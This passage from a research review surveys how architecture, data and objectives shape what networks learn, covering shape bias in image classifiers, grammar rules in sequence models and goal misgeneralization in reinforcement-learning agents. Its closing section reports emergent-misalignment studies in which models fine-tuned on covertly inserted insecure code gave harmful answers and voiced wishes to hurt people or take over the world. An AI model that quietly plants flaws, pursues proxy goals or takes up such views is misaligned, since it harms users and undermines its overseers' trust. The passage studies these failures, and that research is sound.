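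An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 12 of the 72 anagram pairs. Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. At every layer, the ordinary ResNet-50's features were more alike for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces than for two wolves made of different pieces.

The anagram score also tracked another shortcut, reliance on the background, better than the shape-bias score did. It correlated at 0.76 with how much a network relied on the object rather than the background, compared with 0.32 for the shape-bias score. This is good evidence that a network can do well on the cue-conflict test without learning how an object's parts fit together. The anagrams cover only nine animals, though, and an image generator drew them all in a similar style.

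The strongest evidence that training matters comes from two transformers of the same design, ViT-B/16. One, trained on labelled photographs, recognised 17 pairs. The other, SigLIP, was trained to match images with text and recognised 56. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76.4% and 75.0%. The training images and the objective both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

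### The case for broader data

A supporter of data interventions can reply that many of these failures occur because the new data changes too little. Stylized-ImageNet alters texture but does not train a network to ignore watermarks. When Alavi varied every known shortcut, the trade-off disappeared. Mummadi and colleagues got the best robustness from images that varied widely in style but still resembled photographs.

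There is some evidence that the benefit of the developmental visual diet, which alters blur, contrast and colour together, also extends beyond texture. Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures of objects hidden in scenes. Although the diet didn't target scenes, their most shape-biased ResNet-50 trained on it named the scene in only 20% of the pictures, while other networks did so in about 60%. The diet-trained network's features grouped the pictures by hidden object, whereas those of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images grouped them mainly by scene, despite that network's high shape bias. But the diet-trained network failed to name the hidden object in almost two thirds of the pictures.

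Large datasets offer another way to get variety without listing every shortcut. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used UrbanCars to test 194 models that match images with text. None had trained on UrbanCars, so the test measured biases they had learned from their own training images. The researchers ranked the models by accuracy on the group of images each model handled worst, then calculated how well model size and training data predicted the ranking.

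| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one shortcut | Worst group, two shortcuts (UrbanCars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The quality of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which goes too far because the two averages come from different sets of models. Models of the same design also did better when trained on larger and better-filtered datasets.

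Very large datasets can contain the same shortcut as small ones. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, and a watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Pretraining on 3.6 billion images made one transformer rely more on backgrounds when the researchers retrained only its last layer, but not when they fine-tuned the whole network.

### Changing the architecture instead

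Li and colleagues also tested networks of different designs, all trained only on ImageNet. The table shows how much accuracy each network lost when the researchers added a watermark, repainted the image or put the object on a background from another class. The last column shows how much the watermark raised accuracy on cartons. RegNet is a large CNN.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark loss | Repainting loss | Background loss | Carton gain |
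|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 | 30 |
| RegNet | 80.9% | 14.2 | 69.3 | 6.4 | 32 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 8.7 | 57.2 | 6.9 | 34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 6.7 | 62.6 | 5.4 | 26 |

ViT-B/32 is about as accurate as ResNet-50, and it lost much less accuracy to the watermark and somewhat less to repainting. However, it lost slightly more when the background changed, and the watermark still made it much better at recognising cartons. A new architecture can therefore also help with one shortcut and not another. The comparison did not control for training recipes, so some of these differences may not come from architecture.

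Making a network larger is no more reliable. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in transformer size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars. The effect on UrbanCars varied widely, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. The trade-off that Alavi describes also occurs in transformers. In a CLIP transformer, removing one shortcut changed average accuracy in the predicted direction for each group of bird images.

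Keeping only the strongest responses in each layer raised shape bias but not the anagram score. Attention to distant patches mattered more, especially in the middle layers of a high-scoring transformer, while blocking attention to nearby patches had little effect. BagNets, which can't combine distant parts of an image, recognised at most 4 of the 72 pairs. A network therefore needs to be able to connect distant parts, but the labelled ViT-B/16 could do this and recognised only five more pairs than ResNet-50. All of the encoders trained with text were transformers, so the results don't show whether a CNN with the same training would do as well.

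Li and colleagues also changed data and architecture together. They made a separate augmentation for each known shortcut and gave the network several last layers, each trained on one kind of augmented image. Another classifier estimated which kind of change a test image contained, and the network used that estimate to weight the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, the network lost only 2.1 points from a misleading background, 2.7 from a misleading object and 5.9 from both. But an ordinary ResNet-50 that Alavi trained on images with both cues randomized also did well on UrbanCars, reaching 94.1% accuracy on the worst group. On ImageNet, separate last layers worked better than a single last layer trained on the same augmentations, reducing the watermark's effect on cartons from 18 points to 10. The separate layers help only with shortcuts that engineers already know about and can alter in the training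 images.

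## Grammar rules learned from ambiguous sentences

Grammar allows a cleaner test than image classification. Researchers can write down two grammar rules that both fit every training sentence and then check which one a network learned, whereas the rule an image classifier follows when it relies on texture is hard to state exactly. In the most-studied version of this test, a network learns to turn statements into questions. Researchers have varied the architecture, the data and the training objective on this task.

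### Two ways to form a question

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "don't", to the front of the sentence. "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" A learner could follow a linear rule and move the first auxiliary, or a structural rule and move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules also produce the correct question from "The newts do see my yak who does fly", because the main clause's auxiliary comes first. They give different results only when another clause's auxiliary comes before the main clause's.

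| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | The newts who don't fly do see my yak. |
| Structural rule | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |
| Linear rule | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children almost never hear questions of this kind and still learn the structural rule, so they must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, asked which neural networks have such a preference. They trained networks from scratch on sentences from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 75 words. In some examples the network had to turn a statement into a question, and in others it had to copy the statement unchanged. Both rules fitted every question example. Statements like the one about the newts who don't fly appeared only in the copying examples, so the networks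 never saw them turned into questions.

The main score is the share of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary. A network that follows the structural rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

### Recurrent networks and parse trees

McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. An encoder read the statement and a decoder wrote the output. They combined three kinds of recurrent unit with three kinds of attention. Attention lets the decoder use the encoder's earlier states, selecting them by their location alone or by their contents. The table gives the median score of 100 runs.

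| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With attention by location, GRUs and LSTMs mostly followed opposite rules, although engineers often treat them as interchangeable. One reason seems to be that a GRU keeps the numbers in its state between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's state can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words. Limiting the LSTM's state in the same way raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. The networks' preference between the rules therefore depended partly on a design detail with no obvious connection to grammar.

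The random seed also had a large effect. Copies of the simple network with attention by content scored from 17% to 90%, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

A second task showed that the high scores did not reflect a general preference for structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("zebra", so "swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("yaks", so "swim"). None of the ordinary recurrent networks that learned the task scored above 4%.

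The researchers then built a network whose connections followed each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. The encoder combined words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, and the decoder worked in the opposite direction. This network scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense, but it needed the correct trees. With trees that grouped each word with everything after it, the scores fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU scored 35% and 0% when brackets in the text marked the correct phrases. Another network, designed to work out its own tree structure, scored 5% on both tasks.

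The 99% may overstate the tree network's preference, because the decoder received the parse tree of the correct question. That tree still has a place for the auxiliary in the interrupting clause but not in the main clause, which reveals part of the answer. A network with a tree-based encoder and an ordinary decoder scored only 13%.

Even the tree network could learn the linear rule. When McCoy and colleagues added question examples that fitted only one rule, both the tree network and an ordinary GRU learned that rule perfectly, whichever it was. In these experiments, architecture determined which rule a network learned only when the examples fitted both rules.

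### Longer training and more words to predict

Transformers at first seemed to prefer the linear rule too. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) attributed transformers' success with grammar to massive training sets and found no evidence of a helpful bias in the architecture. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that such experiments had stopped too early. Researchers normally end training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stops improving. When Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps, the average score rose from below 40% to almost 90% on questions, and from below 50% to almost 80% on tense.

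Architecture still affected whether this late change occurred. Among tested transformers with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the structural rule, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did.

Longer training was not the only difference from the earlier work. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that Murty and colleagues had also used a different training objective. Suppose a statement, the instruction to form a question and the question itself contain 21 words and punctuation marks in total, and the question starts at the twelfth. The earlier studies penalized errors only in the question:

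$$L_{\text{question}} = -\sum_{i=12}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}) ,$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th item and $p$ is the probability the network gives it after the items before it. Language modelling starts the sum at $i = 1$, so the network also has to learn to predict the statement.

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with five objectives on up to five grammar tasks. Only language modelling led to high scores on every task. On English questions, transformers trained with it averaged about 75%, and some runs reached 100%. A GRU also learned the structural rule with language modelling, but not when the researchers penalized only its errors in the question, so the effect isn't limited to transformers.

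The cleanest comparison kept the sentences and the kind of transformer the same and changed only which words counted towards the loss. When only errors in the question counted, the best version averaged 60%, and three of its five runs were perfect. Some versions did as well as language modelling on German questions and on converting active sentences to passive. The objective therefore affects how likely a network is to learn the structural rule, but a network can learn it without language modelling.

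The objective played a larger role here than Hermann and colleagues found for SimCLR in vision. But part of language modelling's effect comes through the data, because this objective makes the network learn from the statements as well as the questions.

Ahuja and colleagues explain the effect by comparing possible grammars $G$ for the training sentences $D$:

$$P(G \mid D) \propto P(D \mid G)\,P(G) .$$

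The first term on the right is larger for grammars that fit the sentences closely, and the second is larger for simpler grammars. The linear rule looks simpler if the only task is to choose an auxiliary. But a grammar that has to produce whole sentences can be simpler if it reuses the same kinds of phrase in different positions. In a simplified agreement task, transformers tended to learn the structural rule when a structural grammar had the higher probability, and failed to learn it in a case where a linear grammar had the higher probability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a simplicity bias can favour different rules depending on what a network has to predict.

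A network can also contain both rules at once. After 15,000 training steps, one transformer scored 30%. Ahuja and colleagues removed some of its attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, without changing the remaining weights. One choice of heads to remove produced a network that scored 100%, and another produced one that scored 0%. The same procedure didn't work on untrained networks, so it probably hadn't created the rules. Both rules remained detectable for most of training. When the researchers trained on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

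### Statements that change the rule for questions

The copying examples were crucial. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept all the question examples and changed only the statements the network had to copy. They trained transformers with language modelling for 300,000 steps, using 50 random seeds for each version.

With no copying examples, none of the 50 networks learned the structural rule. The result was the same when every extra clause came at the end of the statement, as in "The newts do see my yak who does fly". When every statement had a clause in the middle, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", the networks strongly favoured the structural rule. This arrangement, called center embedding, separates a subject from its verb, so nearby words are a poor guide to which verb form comes next. The networks applied what they had learned from the statements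 to questions, even though the statements didn't show how to form questions.

This result limits what the objective can explain, because language modelling and long training weren't enough without center-embedded statements. Those statements weren't enough by themselves either. Ahuja and colleagues' training set contained them, but their transformers usually failed when trained with other objectives.

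Mixtures of the two kinds of statement produced unstable results. Some runs settled on the structural rule and others on the linear one, even with the same training set. Many never settled, and their scores kept rising and falling while accuracy on familiar sentences remained perfect. An average score can therefore describe individual networks poorly.

What the networks learned also depended on how many different structures the center-embedded statements had. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized those structures without learning a general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule.

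### Pretraining on speech to children

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied both the architecture and the pretraining data of transformers. They pretrained the models to fill in missing stretches of text, using either 5 million words of speech to children or about 10 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on the ambiguous questions.

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
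|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Going from 2 to 8 layers added 24 points when the networks were trained on speech to children and 38 when they were trained on Wikipedia. Training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia added 41 points with 2 layers and 27 with 8. Architecture and data therefore had effects of similar size. Deeper networks also have more parameters, but widening the 8-layer network beyond a moderate size lowered its score, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the benefit of depth.

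The comparison between texts somewhat favors speech to children, because Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining that worked best for it and used the same length for Wikipedia. They also pretrained each network only once. But the difference in the amount of text required was large, since networks pretrained on Wikipedia needed a billion words to score above 50%. Mixing the speech to children into 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not help.

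Speech to children is simple, but Qin and colleagues found that networks needed complex sentences. These findings may be compatible, because their artificial grammar already had a tiny vocabulary. Mueller and Linzen suggest that natural language may be easier to learn from when it repeats the same words often or uses short, clearly structured sentences, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

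Pretraining affects later learning by setting the starting weights, and these can reduce the differences between architectures. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for starting weights that would help networks learn new tasks quickly. One task was to infer a simple rule about objects from five examples. Across four architectures and two ways of presenting the objects, average accuracy ranged from 64% to 73% with random starting weights and from 82% to 86% with the optimized weights. The task did not involve grammar, and all of the architectures did poorly on tasks very different from those used to find the weights.

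Natural text alone has been much less effective at teaching the rule for questions. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers on text meant to resemble what children hear and read. Without fine-tuning the networks on questions, they tested whether the networks gave a correct question a higher probability than an incorrect one. Networks trained on 10 to 100 million words were right 52% to 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Removing the rare sentences that directly support the structural rule made almost no difference. Networks trained on Wikipedia did slightly better, at 59% to 61%, so the advantage of speech to children did not carry over to this test. GPT-2, an older language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79%.

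### Whether designers need to know the rule

McCoy and colleagues' tree network needed the correct parse of every sentence, so its designers had to know the relevant structure in advance. Later researchers got ordinary transformers to learn the structural rule by changing the data, the training objective or the length of training. This difference would matter a great deal where nobody can write down the intended rule, but newer experiments make it less clear-cut.

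In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) replaced the attention in one layer of a transformer with a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. This gave the network a tool for handling sentence structure, but they didn't supply any parse trees. A stack suits sentences in which one clause interrupts another, because the network can store the unfinished clause, process the clause inside it and then return to the first. Their most successful version tracked many possible sequences of storing and removing items at once, so it didn't have to commit to one reading of a sentence.

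They trained all their transformers on the ambiguous examples with language modelling and stopped at the usual point. The transformer with this stack gave the entire correct question an average probability of 32%, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary transformer. Its advantage in choosing the first word, 73% against 65%, was less clear because the five runs of each network varied widely. On a version of the tense task, the stack raised the score from 15% to 48%, but the linear rule still scored slightly higher, at 52%.

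A general-purpose design can therefore encourage structural rules without correct parse trees, though not consistently across tasks. Yang and colleagues also had mixed results when they tried three other changes, including one that used parse trees to guide attention during training. The changes improved knowledge of grammar in general but didn't consistently help with question formation and the other difficult constructions in their test.

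Changing the data can also require knowledge of the rule. Qin and colleagues drew on a long-standing idea in linguistics to test center embedding. Designers who use this method need to know which sentences reveal the structure. This is easier than parsing every sentence, but it still requires some idea of what the network should learn. Language modelling and longer training require no such knowledge, but neither worked without suitable sentences.

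A preference learned from data may also be tied to particular words. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small language models on one language and then on English text with the evidence for the structural rule of verb agreement removed. Including such evidence in the first language raised accuracy on English by only 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. The gain was 5.5 points when English was also the first language. It fell to 0.8 when the researchers gave every English word a new code in the second stage, although the grammar hadn't changed. They froze most of each network's weights before the second stage, so a network free to adapt might transfer more.

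## Which goal a reinforcement learning agent learns

The same rewards can fit two different goals, just as the same sentences can fit two grammar rules. A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If the coin is at the far right of every training level, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads right. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can show which goal the agent has learned.

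### Competence without the intended goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate the problem using two settings of a network's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These give two policies (rules for choosing actions), $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, that both score well in training but act differently in new conditions. Whether training produces $f_{\theta_1}$ or $f_{\theta_2}$ depends on the network's inductive biases and on random effects, such as its starting weights.

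An agent that fails in new conditions may have lost its skills, or it may be using them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues saw both failures in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed that bot and was penalized repeatedly.

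Their definition requires that the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, with little or no extra training, and that its behaviour fits a different goal. It doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proposes a statistical way to tell the failures apart. The method compares how probable a path $\tau$ would be for a system pursuing a goal, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and for one following fixed reactions to its surroundings, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, it has probably learned the wrong goal. On a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that mostly wandered. The researchers generated these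 paths with simple rules. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. In each game, a proxy (an unintended goal correlated with reward in training) no longer matched the intended goal in the test.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
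|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

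In CoinRun, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Even without any such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it didn't ignore the coin completely.

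Small changes helped less in the cheese maze. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One reason may be that going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

Langosco and colleagues write that this kind of failure "depends mostly on" whether the network and its training method have inductive biases that favour a proxy. Their claim applies to training that is varied enough to teach robust skills and that also rewards a proxy. In that case it is close to true by definition, since the rewards fit both the intended goal and the proxy. Their experiments don't show that architecture matters most, because all of their Procgen agents used the same type of CNN, and the learned goal changed when they changed the levels.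 McCoy and colleagues' tree network similarly learned either grammatical rule once some examples fitted only that rule.

Another of their results suggests that the levels are not the only influence. The agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and both use the same convolutional layers. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with high reward. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases. The actor and critic also have different training objectives, which could explain the difference without involving architecture.

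### A colour preference that changes with the seed

The agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line looks like the colour preference that Scimeca and colleagues found in classifiers, but the test is flawed because in many mazes the agent could not see the line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that when the software shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, it erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

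The researchers built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the basic experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although all had learned to reach the yellow line.

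In their explanation, the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels. An agent that uses the green channel can't distinguish a green line from the yellow line it saw in training. An agent that uses the red channel is more likely to choose the yellow gem. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

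The explanation only partly works. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which is visible in only one channel on a black background, and expected this to remove the ambiguity. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

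Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The seed controlled both the starting weights and the particular training levels, so the study can't separate their effects, but it does show that agents with the same architecture, training method and kind of level can learn different goals.

### When shape matters more than colour

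In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference, with shape on average influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained small CNN agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first. The main analysis covered 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects.

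They attribute this to the inductive biases of CNNs. But Langosco and colleagues' agent was also a CNN and favoured colour. The two studies used different CNNs, mazes, objects and image sizes, so the reversal could have several causes. The results for individual features fit the idea that availability matters. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

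Brown and Young built a simple model of these preferences. Let the vector $\phi$ list the features of the training goal and $\phi'$ those of another object. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains for long enough, the model predicts

$$\frac{\text{value of } \phi'}{\text{value of } \phi} = \frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi} ,$$

where $M$ is a table of numbers fitted to the agents' choices. Its diagonal shows how strongly each feature drives learning, and the other entries show how training on one feature affects another. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross at about 63% of the original goal and a red diamond at about 29%. For an agent trained on a red diamond, the formula gives a red cross and a blue diamond about 42% each, so it misses that agent's strong preference for red.

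Agents also kept earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Early visual preferences persisted similarly under Lu and colleagues' developmental diet.

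The content of the earlier training mattered more than its order. The model's prediction error rose from 0.151 to only 0.153 without information about the order of the stages, but to 0.204 with information about only the last stage. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages are more reliable than their individual examples.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

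Randomizing the coin's position is easy for someone who already suspects that the agent is just running right. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a method that doesn't require knowing the proxy. It selects training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return, or total reward, in a level $\theta$ and the return that the agent's policy $\pi$ achieves:

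$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) .$$

Here $V$ is the expected return, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent that pursues a proxy has low regret where the proxy and the intended goal agree, and high regret where they don't.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of the levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that earns nothing in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can leave the wrong goal in place. An adversary that chooses the levels can show the agent only those where the wrong goal fails, and the loss can then approach 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

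One study compared random sampling of training levels with regret-based selection in three mazes. With random sampling, agents in two of the mazes (one with cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests) pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

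In the corner maze, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels distinguished it from the proxy. The most successful method also made edited copies of high-regret levels and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It worked in all three mazes even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the goals. When none did, it worked only if its edits could create such levels.

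Exact calculations of the best return are rarely possible outside simple games. With the best return estimated from the agent's own past scores, the same editing method did worse than random sampling in keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were misleading. Choosing levels with low returns also failed. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels chosen this way were impossible to solve.

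The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. It can find a level where the cheese is not in the corner, but someone must already have specified that the goal is to reach the cheese. Qin and colleagues needed more than this when they chose sentences to reveal a particular grammar rule, but the method still requires a clear definition of success.

A further experiment varied the availability of the dish cue. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and one or more identical grids marking the dish. When few levels distinguished the goals, training on randomly sampled levels was fairly robust with one dish grid. Adding copies made it much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, although the copies contained no new information. Regret-based selection of levels largely removed this effect, working about equally well with any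 number of copies.

### Changing the agent while keeping the game

No published experiment appears to have measured which of two goals an agent learns when its architecture varies but its environment and training method stay fixed. Brown and Young left other architectures to future work, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one basic network design throughout.

The closest comparison is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025), which tested several kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions, most of which were meant to be no harder for people. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to predict where the ball will go. One altered version exposes this shortcut by making the opponent stop moving after it returns the ball.

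Every kind of agent scored lower on the altered games. SCoBots, which work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels, dropped the least, by about 20%. IMPALA, which has a more complex CNN than the other pixel-based agents, still scored above expert humans on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to adapt depends more on its architecture or way of reasoning than on its learning algorithm.

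These results make an effect of architecture plausible, but they don't show that architecture changes an agent's goal. A lower score can come from a loss of skill, and the Pong agent may still be trying to win when it misjudges the ball. Most of the agents also came from separate projects with different training methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a related approach that hides every pixel outside the game's objects before the image reaches a CNN. This changes the agent's input but not the CNN, so it is closer to a data intervention than an architectural one.

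### How far a goal resembles a cue

The analogy with classifiers is closest in the maze with the yellow line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise walked to an object, and colour or shape affected which object it recognised as the target. A classifier trained on yellow lines could make the same mistake with a yellow gem. Evidence about visual cues is therefore relevant to how agents identify their targets.

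Shape-bias scores are less relevant to the keys and chests. An agent needs keys to open chests, so collecting them is a useful step towards the reward, and keys are also easier to get. The agent kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use. An image classifier takes no such intermediate steps, so its shape-bias score can't be used to predict whether a network will treat a useful step as a goal.

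Agents also influence their own training data. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. An architecture that took longer to learn to chop might have encountered the shortage later, or not at all. Two architectures can therefore receive different training data from the same environment, so an experiment that compares them would have to record what each agent encountered as well as which goal it learned.

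## Which goals and values a language model generalizes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They pretrain it to predict text in a large collection of documents, train it further to behave as an assistant, and may then fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of one task. Those examples rarely determine how the model should behave on other tasks. Just as the agent in CoinRun could learn to seek the coin or to run right, a model trained to give programmers faulty code could learn a habit specific to code or a general way of treating people. Only its answers to questions on other subjects can show which it learned.

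### From insecure code to harmful answers

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, some of its answers to questions unrelated to programming were harmful, and some expressed a willingness to hurt people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

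*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study's two control datasets. One contained code without security flaws. The other contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the user explicitly asked for it for educational purposes. In the original dataset, the assistant inserted the flaws without telling the user. According to *TAME* (2026), which studies which words in the training answers cause the effect, the educational requests largely prevented the broader misalignment. The model learned to write the same flawed code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the harmful answers.

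*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code with four models. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored how aligned the answers were from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
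| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code reduced alignment far more than training on secure code in every model. Alibaba's two Qwen models also became less aligned after training on secure code, so about a third of Qwen3's 32-point drop after training on insecure code was not due to security flaws. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge. The differences between the models are weak evidence about the effects of architecture, because the researchers retrained all the weights of the GPT models but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the Qwen models. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

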